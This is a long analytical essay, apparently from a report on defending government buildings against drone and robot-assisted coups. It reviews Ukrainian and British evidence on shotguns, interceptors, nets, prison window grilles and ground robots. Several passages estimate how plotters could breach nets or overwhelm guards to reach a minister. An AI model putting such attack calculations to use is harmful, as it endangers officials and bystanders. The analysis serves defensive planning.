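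A study of Russian tactics by Ukraine's special operations command concludes that shotguns work only at close range against slow, low targets, with a maximum of 50 to 75 m. The German publication Hartpunkt obtained the study, and Militarnyi summarises it in *Ukrainian SOF analyzes Russia's use of shotguns to protect against FPV drones*. According to the study, the drone threat has become so great that every vehicle near the front and every infantry group should have a shooter. Russian shooters work with a detector that can pick up drones at up to 1,000 m and with jammers that reach farther than the gun. Where the Russians know the routes that Ukrainian drones take, they post several shooters along them.

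For guards at a ministry, the detector may matter as much as the gun. A warning at 1,000 m gives 32 seconds against a drone flying at 112 km/h, enough to get people indoors and raise a weapon. But radio detectors miss drones controlled by fibre-optic cable, so somebody has to watch and listen for them. Reardon doubts that a soldier assigned to this job could do anything else. A four-sided building would therefore need at least four people on each shift who did nothing but look for drones.

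The US Army has begun its own measurements. *Learning Lessons from Ukraine* (Strout, 2026) reports that on 5–7 May 2026, soldiers at a range near Fort Bragg, North Carolina, fired several types of ammunition at FPV drones flying faster than 64 km/h while engineers collected data. The article contains no results. Schwennesen's demonstration at Fort Leavenworth two weeks later used only clay targets.

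Training is at least quick. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine proves simple weapons can beat high-tech drones* (2025) describes a Ukrainian shotgun course that taught nearly 400 soldiers in seven months. *Golden Dome's Innermost Layer* (Burgess, 2026), which argues for shotguns at American air bases, retells an experiment by Curtis LeMay, later head of the US Air Force. Before the Second World War, LeMay had bomber crews take the standard aerial gunnery course, shoot clay targets until the cartridges ran out, then repeat the course. By his account, their scores rose by 300 per cent. This is one commander's recollection and concerns machine guns, but it suggests that skill at hitting flying targets carries over from one weapon to another.

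Machines may eventually do the aiming. According to the Ukrainian study, remotely controlled gun mounts were too slow for close-range work. However, Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (August 2026) described a demonstration in which a 12-gauge turret on a pickup truck shredded two targets as they flew over. Nobody has published how often the turret misses.

### Stories from the front

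There seems to be no reliable hit rate for shotguns against drones in combat. Army Recognition's *Ukrainian Special Forces Reveal Shotgun Tactics Against Aerial Drones* refers to "high drone kill probabilities" at short range but gives no figure. Many videos show successful shots, but soldiers are much less likely to post their misses.

The more detailed accounts are sobering. In the International Legion's *Between life and death*, an FPV chases a pickup truck carrying six soldiers, some of them wounded, across open country. The soldiers shot it down, but one of them alone fired 20 to 25 times. Fensom says that his unit leaves its jammers off most of the time, because the Russians target them, and accepts that the first drone will get through. The soldiers switch on the jammer and bring up the shotguns only after that. An infantry squad in the open may survive this way, but it is a poor way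 to protect a particular minister, whom the first drone could kill.

Soldiers without a shotgun have tried other last-chance weapons. Mezha's *Weapon of last chance* describes hand-held net guns that throw a net 3.5 m square over a distance of 25 to 30 m. One maker says that a volunteer with three of them brought down two drones during an evacuation. Ukraine also makes a rifle cartridge that fires three brass balls, which could be useful to guards who already carry rifles. On a firing range, it downed FPVs at 35 to 60 m. Homemade versions work badly. Militarnyi's *Shotgun Cartridges for AK Rifles Show Limited Effectiveness Against Drones* reports that a Ukrainian drone hit by one was soon flying again.

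### What falls on the street

In the Third Assault Brigade's test, the only drone brought down by an anti-drone charge crashed in flames and barely missed the shooter. If it had been a real attack drone, its explosive might also have gone off. When one motor fails, the others may speed up and throw the drone sideways, so the shooter can't predict where it will land. A burning lithium battery is also very hard to put out. A net can set off the drone's explosive by pressing the contact wires on its nose. Taras Oliinyk, who teaches shooting at Ukraine's National Military University, told Mezha that soldiers should take good cover first and fire only if there is no other way out. For palace guards, this means getting people away from the windows before anyone fires.

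Burgess argues that shotguns suit built-up areas because stray pellets lose speed quickly and typically fall harmlessly, whereas longer-range guns endanger civilians farther away. He is right about pellets falling back to the ground, but FPVs often fly low. A guard who fires along a street at head height, or towards the upper floors of a block of flats, can wound people within the same 50 m in which he can hit the drone.

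A 2 kg drone that falls from 50 m would, ignoring air resistance, hit the ground at about 113 km/h with 980 joules of energy, roughly 200 times what a lead pellet carries 50 m from the gun. *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023), which models the risk from drones falling on cities, estimates the chance of serious injury from the impact energy. It treats direct harm to people inside a car as very unlikely, and it does not cover drones that carry explosives. People on foot lack a car's protection, and a coup would probably bring crowds onto the streets around the buildings the guards were defending.

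### Drones that hunt drones

An interceptor drone can reach a camera drone watching a square from 150 m up, which is beyond a shotgun's range. The Kyiv Independent describes the usual Ukrainian interceptor as an FPV drone that its pilot either flies into the enemy drone or detonates beside it. Some interceptors carry guns instead, and one brigade's shotgun-armed drone has destroyed more than 20 Russian drones, according to Militarnyi's *30th Brigade's shotgun drone destroyed over 20 Russian UAVs*. The brigade has not said how many the drone missed.

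Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in a single year, and *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, puts their mission success rate above 60 per cent. In October 2025, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy claimed 68 per cent against Shaheds (Khomenko, *Zelenskyy*). Both figures come from a government that wants allies to pay for more interceptors, and neither comes with a count of launches. If 60 per cent is right and each attempt is independent, sending two interceptors at one target would stop it 84 per cent of the time, and sending three would stop it 94 per cent of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, because fog or a lost radar track can make them all fail together.

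Other official percentages measure the share of drones that interceptors bring down, not how often an interceptor hits its target. In February 2026 Ukraine's air force said that interceptors accounted for 30 per cent of the drones it destroyed, according to Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. Around Kyiv, where the defences are densest, interceptors brought down 70 per cent of Shaheds that month, according to a statement by the army's commander reported by Gwara Media (2026). The share of Shaheds brought down by interceptors doubled in the four months to May, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*.

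Faster drones are much harder to stop. The trade site C-UAS Hub puts the top speed of an ordinary Shahed at about 185 km/h and that of the most advanced variants at an estimated 370 km/h. In the last week of November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jet-powered Shaheds and neutralised 91 per cent of other drones, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). About 255 jets and 70 other drones got past the defences. The interception rates include drones stopped by missiles, guns and, for the slower drones, probably jamming, so interceptor drones alone would have done worse. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) had reported progress against the jets in October, but also that the Starlink disruptions threatened it.

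| Target | Best available figure for 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type drones around Kyiv | 70% in February | Drones brought down by interceptors |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | 77% in late November | Drones shot down by all air defences |
| All other drones in the same attacks | 91% in late November | Drones neutralised by all air defences |
| FPV drones | No reliable rate | – |

The empty row matters most for a coup. Success rates against Shaheds are a poor guide to how well interceptors would stop an FPV launched nearby. A Shahed is large and may fly for hours, so the defenders have time to track it and put a pilot in position. An FPV launched from a rooftop 2 km from parliament and flying at 112 km/h arrives in 64 seconds. If the guards need 20 seconds to notice it and another 20 to get an interceptor into the air, the pilot has 24 seconds to find a target 30 cm wide among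 the buildings and hit it.

Flying an interceptor is also difficult. A team from the US Army's 173rd Airborne Brigade achieved the army's first drone-on-drone kill in 2025. In *Paratroopers Make History with U.S. Army's First Drone-on-Drone Kill* (French, 2025), Lieutenant Francesco La Torre says it was "way harder" than a famous scene in *Star Wars*. Until software can steer interceptors, each one in the air needs its own trained pilot, so a few drones arriving together could occupy every pilot on duty.

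Interceptors look more promising against drones doing the second job in Forethought's scenario, which is patrolling a captured capital for days. These drones have to stay in the air, often flying slowly and in view, and the defenders can choose when to attack. Even a pilot who needed three attempts for each kill could wear down such a fleet if the plotters didn't find him first.

### Baghdad, 7 November 2021

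Before dawn on 7 November 2021, drones carrying explosives attacked the residence of the Iraqi prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in Baghdad's fortified Green Zone. Iraqi security officials said at the time that guards brought down two of three drones. The third hit the residence and wounded several of his guards, but Kadhimi survived.

It is unclear how the guards stopped the two drones, so the attack is not evidence for any particular weapon. If the officials' count is right, the guards, working at night and presumably with little warning, did about as well as Ukraine's interceptor pilots say they do against Shaheds. A defence that stops two drones in three would force plotters who need 10,000 to send 30,000, but an attacker who wants to kill one person would only have to send three drones instead of one.

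## What have nets and window grilles achieved on roads and at prisons?

Guards must notice a drone before they can stop it with jammers, shotguns or interceptors, but a net over a courtyard works even when nobody is watching. Because a net physically blocks the drone rather than its signals, it also works against fibre-optic and autonomous drones. Ukraine has put nets over more than 2,200 km of road since April 2025, and prisons in England and Wales have been adding nets and window grilles to keep out smugglers' drones. Ukrainian and British officials publish how much they have built or spent, but very little about how many drones the barriers have stopped.

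### What happens when a drone hits a net

When a drone flies into a net, its propellers tangle in the cords and it hangs there or falls. In the eastern Ukrainian town of Izium, the risk of tangling discourages pilots from diving at cars and people, according to Michigan Public (2026).

An FPV may still explode when it hits the net, so the people underneath are safer if the net is farther away from them. Fragments fly outwards in all directions, so the number that hit a person falls with the square of the distance. Somebody 4 m from the explosion is hit by about a sixteenth as many as somebody 1 m away. Many FPVs carry a shaped charge, which pierces armour with a jet of metal that breaks up after a short flight through the air.

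A window grille keeps an explosion much less distant than a net does, because its bars or mesh sit close to the glass. It can keep a drone out of the room, which matters now that fibre-optic FPVs can fly along corridors and down stairs, but an explosive that goes off against the grille is still right beside the window. This limitation is acceptable at prisons, because the drones flown there carry parcels rather than explosives.

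Nets also make it harder for pilots to aim and reduce the effect of dropped munitions, according to ArmyInform's *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026). The local news outlet MOST reported that municipal workers in Kherson, a southern city within easy reach of Russian drones, found a Russian grenade dropped by a drone while they were clearing leaves from the nets.

Heavier drones are harder for nets to stop, because a 10 kg drone hits with five times the energy of a 2 kg FPV at the same speed. DW reports that makeshift nets of donated fishing and construction netting often deflect or slow small FPVs but can't stop heavy drones. A net may still foil an attack even if a drone pierces it. Kherson's governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, told MOST that Russian Molniya drones, which are shaped like small aeroplanes, had pierced nets over military targets but fallen onto the road without reaching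 them.

### Holes, doors and winter

People and vehicles have to get in and out, so netted roads have open ends and netted buildings have doors. A pilot who finds the opening can fly a drone under the net. Prokudin says no drone has yet flown through Kherson's net tunnels, but he is responsible for the nets and does not say how many attempts there have been. His deputy, Oleksandr Tolokonnikov, says the nets do not guarantee complete protection, MOST reported.

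A net is also weaker after it has stopped a drone. Calibre Defence has speculated that attackers might develop drones that cut or burn a hole for others to enter, and the explosion of an ordinary FPV drone could presumably tear one too. If the first drone always made a usable hole, plotters would need two drones for each netted opening. If only one attempt in three did so, they would need four on average, three to make the hole and one to fly through it. At that rate, they would have to send 40,000 drones to get 10,000 through separate nets, and four instead of one to attack a single minister behind one window.

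The second drone still has to find the hole, perhaps through smoke and dangling cord, and the first explosion warns everybody in the building. Even a breached net is useful if the guards use that minute to move the minister to an inner room.

Nets cope with many drones attacking at once better than a guard with a shotgun does, because each drone that strikes a different part of the net hits undamaged netting. The net loses this advantage when drones hit the same place one after another, which is easier for a team that has planned the attack than for pilots attacking lorries as they appear.

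Nets need constant upkeep. Storms and snow damaged the supports of Ukraine's road nets in the winter of 2025–26, and the motoring site Auto24 reports that builders have since switched to sturdier ones. In February 2026 crews added 125 km of netting and restored another 55 km, according to *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In July they built 215 km and restored 16.5 km, the ministry said in *More safe kilometres* (2026). Repairs equalled 44 per cent of new netting in February and 8 per cent in July. Russian attacks probably caused some of the damage, but the ministry does not say how much.

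Many cheap nets are plastic and can burn. Kherson spent more than a year testing nets, including for strength after a week in a freezer. Prokudin told the Odessa Journal that the three types it chose do not burn the way ordinary nets do. A government that bought whatever netting was on sale during a crisis would not have such test results.

### More than 2,200 km of road

Ukraine nets its roads because Russia uses drones to hunt vehicles as far as 15 to 30 km behind the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road* (2026). Military engineers from the State Special Transport Service install most of the nets. The defence ministry reported in *The State Special Transport Service set up more than 534 km* (2026) that they netted 534 km in seven regions in 2025. Most of those regions border the fighting, but 52 km was in the region around Kyiv.

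They had added 1,066 km by mid-July 2026 and more than 1,560 km by the end of September, according to Ukrinform's *Від початку року розгорнули понад 1560 кілометрів антидронового захисту ключових доріг* (2026). UNN's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026) gives the latest total, more than 2,200 km from April 2025 to mid-November 2026. Subtracting the 534 km from 2025 leaves about 1,670 km for 2026.

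| Period | New netting | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | 534 km | About 2 km |
| February 2026 | 125 km | 4.5 km |
| July 2026 | 215 km | 6.9 km |
| August 2026 | 213 km | 6.9 km |
| September 2026 | Almost 170 km | 5.7 km |
| October to mid-November 2026 | About 100 km | About 2 km |

The August figure comes from *213 km of anti-drone defences were installed on key roads in August* (2026). The last row is the difference between two rounded totals, so it is approximate, but the work clearly slowed in the autumn.

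In early 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, set a target of netting 4,000 km of road that year. He said that crews had reached 12 km a day in February and would reach 20 km a day in March. Crews netted 125 km in February, but 12 km a day would have produced 336 km, so he was probably describing the best days. From mid-November, crews would have to net about 52 km a day to meet the target by the end of the year. Even at July's pace, they would finish the year with just under 2,000 km, about half the target.

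Ukraine fell far behind its plan for netting roads, even though soldiers were dying on the unprotected ones. Crews have to drive piles into frozen ground and work under attack, sometimes running for the trees. ArmyInform gives their best rate as 3 km a day on one road. A Kherson official told MOST that crews there sometimes manage 500 m a day, and that each kilometre costs about a million hryvnias. Loyalist guards could put up netting safely before a coup, but they could not add much once drones were overhead.

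The programme is becoming more ambitious. In October 2026 Ukraine approved a strategy up to 2028 that makes protecting routes from drones a national priority, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*. Netting already covers the whole town of Izium, the closest example so far to a netted government district.

### Have the nets reduced losses?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of vehicle losses on a road before and after nets were installed. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) provides the nearest thing to a starting figure, but there is no matching later figure. It quotes a Ukrainian serviceman who said in the summer of 2025 that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on the T0515 highway near Pokrovsk, so soldiers had to carry supplies on foot. It also cites a claim by electronic-warfare specialist Serhii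 Beskrestnov that FPV attacks along highways caused 70 per cent of injuries in the area, based on data from one medical facility.

ArmyInform calls the nets highly effective because they have caught "more than one enemy drone". This shows that nets can catch drones, but not what proportion they catch. Euromaidan Press goes further, writing that nothing could move near the front without netting, but it doesn't give a count of drones stopped either.

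The behaviour of people who use the roads is better evidence. The director of a hospital near the front told AFP that his ambulances take long detours because nets do not yet cover all the roads, which reduces patients' chances of survival (PTV News, *Ukraine covers frontline roads with anti-drone nets*). The drivers see the wrecks and, though they could be wrong, they must believe that netted roads are much safer if they accept a longer journey with a dying patient.

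A fall in losses would be hard to interpret anyway. The army has been moving supplies from lorries to ground robots, which carried out more than 66,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first half of 2026, so there are fewer lorries to hit. Jammers and mobile anti-drone teams also protect some of the same roads. Pilots who find one road netted can attack vehicles on another, so nets could save vehicles on one road without reducing total losses. Similarly, in a capital, a pilot who finds a ministry netted might attack the television tower instead.

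The road programme therefore supports a fairly weak claim about coups. Nets stop or divert some FPV drones, enough for an army to keep paying for them, but nobody can say whether they stop 30 per cent or 90 per cent. Plotters who need 10,000 drones to get through would have to send about 14,300 in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

Ukraine's nets also shelter the ground robots that travel underneath them. If plotters sent ground robots down a netted street, the nets would protect the robots from the guards' drones.

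### Drones over English and Welsh prisons

Prisons have the longest civilian record of defending fixed buildings against drones. Smugglers use drones to fly drugs, phones and other goods over the wall, often straight to a cell window. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service recorded 1,497 drone incidents in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, down 13 per cent from 1,712 the year before (HMPPS (2026)). Before that fall, incidents had risen from 1,196 in the year to March 2024, and sightings had grown by more than 750 per cent between 2019 and 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026).

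The fall of 215 is probably too large to be due to chance. If flights were independent, a yearly count of about 1,700 would typically vary by around 40 either way. Gangs make several runs in a row, which increases the variation, but probably not enough to explain the fall.

The barriers may not deserve the credit. In the same financial year, 2025–26, HMPPS committed about £40 million to high-risk prisons for measures against drones such as window grilles and netting. But the National Audit Office found that work to improve window security had taken several years at some prisons, so many of the grilles may have gone up too late to affect the count. HMPPS warns against attributing the trend to any one security measure, and its bulletin does not compare prisons that received grilles with those that did not.

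Other figures from the same year don't settle the matter. Staff found drugs on 26,630 occasions, 1 per cent more than the year before and the highest number on record. If grilles had cut off a major supply route, one might expect fewer finds. But staff may have searched harder, and drugs also arrive by post, through the gate and with corrupt employees. Synthetic opioids complicate the count further because they are so potent that one flight can deliver many more doses than before. The number of prisoners who take drugs would be a better measure, but HMPPS has had no robust national figure from random tests since 2017–18.

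### Why the prisons took so long

HMPPS had money for security well before drones became a major smuggling route. It received £100 million for a security programme from 2019–20 to 2021–22, but spent only 75 per cent of it on the programme and the rest on day-to-day operations. The largest underspend was on security at prison gates. A later drug strategy allocated £114 million for the three years to 2024–25, which the government cut to £97 million. HMPPS spent £67 million of that. Both programmes covered much more than drones, so we cannot tell from these sums how much netting went unbuilt. But with so much of the money not spent as planned, a site's budget for protection is a poor guide to how much protection it has.

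The National Audit Office attributes the underspend on the drug strategy to late approvals in the first year, cuts to the scope of some projects to save money, and slow recruitment. The buildings made things worse because some prisons are old or legally protected as historic, and the cost of overdue repairs doubled from £0.9 billion in early 2020 to £1.8 billion by September 2024. Managers must also weigh security work against the need to keep as many cells as possible in use.

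Governments would face similar obstacles at their own buildings. Many parliaments and presidential palaces are also historic, and their occupants may object to bars on the windows even more than prison governors object to leaving cells empty. Governments would also be guarding against an attack that has never happened, while prison governors see drones every week.

Security equipment also needs upkeep and trained staff. The National Audit Office found some broken security equipment that nobody had repaired. An internal audit found that 40 per cent of the prisons it sampled had incomplete or inaccurate records of who had trained to use technology such as X-ray body scanners. Prisons use those scanners every day, whereas guards waiting years for a coup would have less reason to notice that a detector had stopped working.

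### Drones that nobody sees

The prison count misses an unknown number of flights because HMPPS includes a drone only if a member of staff saw it. It leaves out drones that staff heard but did not see, and those that only a neighbour saw. Several drones seen at the same time count as one incident, which would make the record nearly useless for studying attempts to overwhelm defences with many drones at once.

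A change in the share of drone flights that staff see can therefore hide a change in the number of flights. Suppose that staff saw half of all flights in the year to March 2025, so that the 1,712 incidents represent 3,424 flights. If barriers then cut flights to 2,400 but better detectors helped staff to see three-quarters of them, recorded incidents would rise to 1,800, and the barriers would seem to have failed. If instead tired staff saw only 40 per cent, the 1,497 incidents actually recorded the next year would mean about 3,740 flights, more than the year before. These shares are invented, because nobody has published the real one for England and Wales. In the United States, the Justice Department's inspector general likewise warned in 2020 that federal prisons were probably undercounting drones.

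Failing to notice drone flights matters less for a prison with good grilles than for guards with shotguns, because a grille works whether or not anyone detects the drone. But these missed flights suggest that guards who rely on their eyes and ears might not notice a drone for a long time, especially if the pilot is only filming, so plotters could study a palace this way for months.

One remedy is to look for the pilot. JIATF 401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a guide from a US joint task force on countering drones, advises local authorities to patrol well outside the fence and train officers to recognise people who loiter with controllers or unusual antennas. According to the guide, most commercial drones near a stadium probably have an operator 1 to 3 miles away. A circle with a 1-mile radius covers about 8 km², and a 3-mile radius raises that to about 73 km².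 In a city centre, even the smaller area contains far too many rooftops, parked vans and hotel rooms for a few patrols to check. Patrols can still make the nearest ones risky to use, and pushing the pilot farther away makes the jammers beside the building more effective.

British guidance relies more on the public. In *Countering Threats From Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023), the National Protective Security Authority, which advises important sites in the United Kingdom, recommends enlisting staff, neighbours and visitors to report drones. It also tells sites to decide on their response beforehand, because control rooms will have no time to confer once an incident starts. That advice applies even more strongly in a coup, when a guard may be unable to reach his superiors or unsure whose side they are on. However, the guidance explicitly excludes military drones, so it is a plan for dealing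 with nuisances, spies and terrorists rather than an attempt to take over the state.

### Smugglers and plotters

The 1,497 recorded incidents average about four a day across all prisons in England and Wales. In a coup, a single wave could bring more drones in a minute than one prison records in several years. Prisons therefore offer no evidence about how barriers hold up when many drones attack at once.

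Smugglers also have different aims from coup plotters. They need the parcel to arrive intact and usually want the drone back, so a grille that might snag it can send them to another window or prison. The JIATF 401 guide similarly says that modest obstacles can deter cheap consumer drones. A plotter's FPV destroys itself anyway, so its pilot loses nothing extra by hitting the net. Deterrence may account for much of what barriers achieve at prisons, but it would count for little in a coup.

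Protecting a leader from explosive drones requires a higher success rate than keeping parcels out of a prison. A prison that blocks nine deliveries in ten has done very well, because the tenth parcel harms some prisoners but doesn't bring down the institution. A single explosive drone may kill the prime minister, and if each of ten drones has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting past the barrier, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. Barriers would be more useful for keeping a building in government hands, where the plotters need to get many machines through, than for protecting one person who has to stay near a window.

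Smugglers have more time than plotters to find gaps. They can come back for years and learn which windows lack grilles, losing a few drones in the process. Plotters may get only one attempt, and a test flight into the net around a ministry would alert the guards. But plotters can photograph the building from the street, and the guards also get only one attempt. They might not discover a gap until the first drone comes through it, whereas a prison that finds one can close it within weeks.

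JIATF 401 recommends protecting selected points, such as entrances and power equipment, instead of enclosing a whole site. This is cheaper and makes sense against a drone operator looking for an easy target. But plotters who have chosen their building in advance will look for unprotected windows, so the guards have to choose the right points to protect.

People inside a building can also defeat its barriers. When inspectors visited HMP Manchester, a high-security prison, in autumn 2024, they found that prisoners were burning holes in their windows so that drones could keep making deliveries. A minister has no such motive, but a cleaner or a junior official might open a window for money or out of conviction. The plotters would first have to find that person and trust them to keep quiet, and using robots was supposed to make that kind of recruiting unnecessary.

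## What stops a ground robot?

A net over a street does not stop a ground robot. Most of the evidence about what does comes from Ukraine's fields and ruined towns, where the main dangers to ground robots are FPV drones, mines and mud. Guards in a capital would probably have few attack drones and no minefields. But they would have stairs, locked doors and thick walls, and armies in Ukraine still mostly send soldiers rather than robots to get past those.

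### Drones, mines and mud

FPV drones destroy the most ground robots. A soldier of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade calls them "the number-one threat" in Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025). Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Russian drones account for most Ukrainian losses. AFP reported in The Standard's *How Ukrainian soldiers use robots to evacuate wounded colleagues* that a typical ground robot travels at 15 km/h or less, so drone pilots can easily find and hit it. Many units therefore move their robots only at night. Darkness helps less in cold weather, because the robot's heat shows up clearly on a thermal camera.

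Stopping one robot can take many drones. Euromaidan Press's *Four ground robots for one evacuation* describes a mission in which about 15 Russian FPVs and artillery attacked one robot. The exchange can still favour the defender on cost, because 15 radio-controlled FPVs at $350 each cost $5,250, while a Ukrainian ground robot costs $10,000 to $30,000.

Mines break wheels and tracks, but they don't always stop the robot. In late May 2026, a Ukrainian robot carrying a wounded soldier ran over two anti-personnel mines and still reached its destination, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. Few governments would mine streets that their own citizens use, so mines probably wouldn't be used to defend a capital.

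Small-arms fire also destroys robots, as Bidochko notes, but nobody seems to have published how many it destroys. This is a serious gap for guards, whose most common weapon is a rifle or pistol. A robot, like a drone, is stranded when it loses its link to its operator, and it is then easy to hit.

Terrain is the cause of failure most relevant to a city. Maksym Shtrul, who commands a Ukrainian medical company, told Army FM that one glide bomb can leave a crater 5 m deep in a road and that a fallen tree can block a route completely. His robots cannot cross rivers, and they get stuck in mud. A drone would fly over all of these. A lorry parked across a gateway also blocks the route, and guards can choose where to park it.

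### How long a robot lasts

If every mission carries the same risk *p* of losing the robot, the robot lasts 1/*p* missions on average. This lets readers compare reports that use different measures.

The lowest loss rate comes from a robot company in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade. Its commander told Small Wars Journal in the summer of 2025 that it had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an FPV drone and one to an operator's mistake. *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) quotes a commander who says robots near Kupiansk, in the north-east, once lasted 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four. He blames FPV drones and mines. Supply robots near Pokrovsk last an average of two trips, according to The Insider.

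| Place and time | Reported losses or lifespan | Implied loss per mission |
|---|---|---|
| 92nd Assault Brigade, summer 2025 | 2 robots in 60 missions | 3% |
| Near Kupiansk, earlier in the war | 12 to 15 missions | 7–8% |
| Near Kupiansk, August 2026 | 3 or 4 missions | 25–33% |
| Near Pokrovsk | 2 missions | 50% |
| Rescue of one soldier, autumn 2025 | 6 robots in 7 attempts | 86% |

The rate in the first row is imprecise, because two losses in 60 missions are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 11 per cent. But the differences between rows are too large to be chance. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, one Ukrainian robot made 18 trips in a month. At Pokrovsk's loss rate, a robot would have about a 1 in 260,000 chance of surviving that many trips, so this one must have had a much safer route. An officer quoted in the same article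 says that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. Some of those robots presumably got stuck or turned back, so this is not a loss rate.

In the famous case in the last row of the table, a Ukrainian soldier lay wounded for 33 days in a Russian-controlled settlement, and his rescuers lost six robots trying to reach him. Four of the six belonged to neighbouring units, according to *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025). The seventh robot covered 64 km in just under six hours, 37 km of it on a wheel damaged by a mine. A drone also dropped a munition on it, but an armoured capsule protected the soldier. The case became famous because it was extreme, so it is a poor guide to ordinary losses. But it shows that a determined operator with enough machines can keep trying until one gets through.

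Another widely quoted figure comes from Maksym Vasylchenko, the head of Tencore, which makes ground robots and sells replacements for those lost. Bidochko reports that in late 2025 Vasylchenko said one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, or 60 to 150 a month. He did not say how many missions the brigade ran. In November 2025, 67 Ukrainian units ran about 2,900 robot missions, an average of 43 each. The brigade must therefore have been far busier than average, or he was describing its worst days.

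Even a high rate of loss would not deter rich plotters. If the defenders stopped half of the robots, the plotters would have to send 200 to get 100 through, and the extra 100 would cost $3 million at $30,000 each.

Loss rates might also be much lower in a coup, because the robots would not have to go as far. If a robot has a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed on a 20 km supply route, and the danger is spread evenly, the risk per kilometre is under 2 per cent. Plotters who unloaded their robots from a van 1 km from parliament would expose them to very little of the danger that a Ukrainian supply robot faces over several hours. To stop them, loyalist guards would have to make the last few hundred metres far more dangerous than an average stretch of the front.

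### Counting destroyed Russian robots

Ukraine's General Staff began publishing a count of destroyed Russian ground robots on 3 May 2026, starting with a total of 1,306 since the full-scale invasion began, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of December 6, 2026* (2026) lists 3,311, an average increase of about nine a day.

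Independent counts are far lower. The Insider reports that the websites Oryx and Válka.online, which count only losses visible in photographs or video, had found 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian robots lost by 1 April 2026. The General Staff's figure for Russian losses a month later was 18 times as high. Photographs miss many losses, but Ukrainian units also have a reason to exaggerate, because they earn points towards new equipment for the strikes they report. They have to document each strike, which limits exaggeration but may not eliminate it.

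Ukraine's own figures also conflict. In November 2026, Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 Russian robots that year, but its General Staff's total since 2022 was then 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). "Hit" may include robots that Russia repaired or that Ukraine hit twice. None of these counts gives a loss rate, because nobody outside the Russian army knows how many robots it sent.

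Ukraine also says that these losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. If so, this is a rare real-world example of an army replacing lost machines with people, as the third premise about coups requires. But Russia already had soldiers it could order to go, while plotters who lost their robots would first have to find volunteers.

### The robot at the crossroads

The best evidence that a ground robot can hold a place comes from Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade. In 2025 the brigade used a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, to guard a village crossroads for 45 days. No Russian attack got past the robot, and the brigade lost nobody, according to ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025). The manufacturer prices it at $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*.

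The ground robot that held a position for six weeks did so with help from drones and regular breaks for servicing. Drones watched the area continuously and showed the operator where to aim, a spokesperson says in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). Each service took about four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries, its commander says in Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026). On that schedule, the robot was out of action for 4 to 8 per cent of the time.

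According to The Insider, however, operators sent the robot out every morning and brought it back every evening. If so, it did not hold the crossroads at night. The accounts also differ on the crew's distance, with one giving 4 km from the front and another 10 km from the robot. All of them originate with the unit or the manufacturer, and none includes the number or size of the attacks.

Even the least flattering account is bad news for guards, because a robot that can control a crossroads by day for six weeks could control the street outside a television station for the two or three days that matter in a coup. The battery it had in 2025 would be good enough if there were a safe place nearby to change it. Guards who could not destroy the robot might still reach that place, or stop the robot from getting back to it.

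### Positions captured by robots

In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured an enemy position without infantry for the first time in the war. He said that the Russians there surrendered and that Ukraine lost nobody. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* points out that he did not say where or when this happened. Without those details, nobody outside the army can check how strongly the Russians held the position or how soon Ukrainian soldiers arrived.

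Two better-described operations suggest what may have happened. In both, machines did the fighting and people took the positions afterwards. In the summer of 2025 the Third Assault Brigade attacked a fortified Russian shelter in the Kharkiv region with drones and two ground robots carrying explosives. The first robot blew up the entrance. As the second approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign to surrender. Drones escorted two of them to the nearest Ukrainian position, and infantry who had waited about 5 km away then took over the shelter without firing a shot. In February 2026, near Kupiansk, robots attacked positions held by ten Russians before Ukrainian units moved in.

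Other soldiers have surrendered to armed robots. Three Russians did so near Lyman in January 2026. The Lowy Institute says this was probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. In the village of Ternuvate, a robot fired its machine gun at a building until the Russian troops inside came out and lay down in front of it. Ukraine's defence minister said uncrewed systems had led more than 100 Russians to surrender that winter, but his figure includes surrenders to drones.

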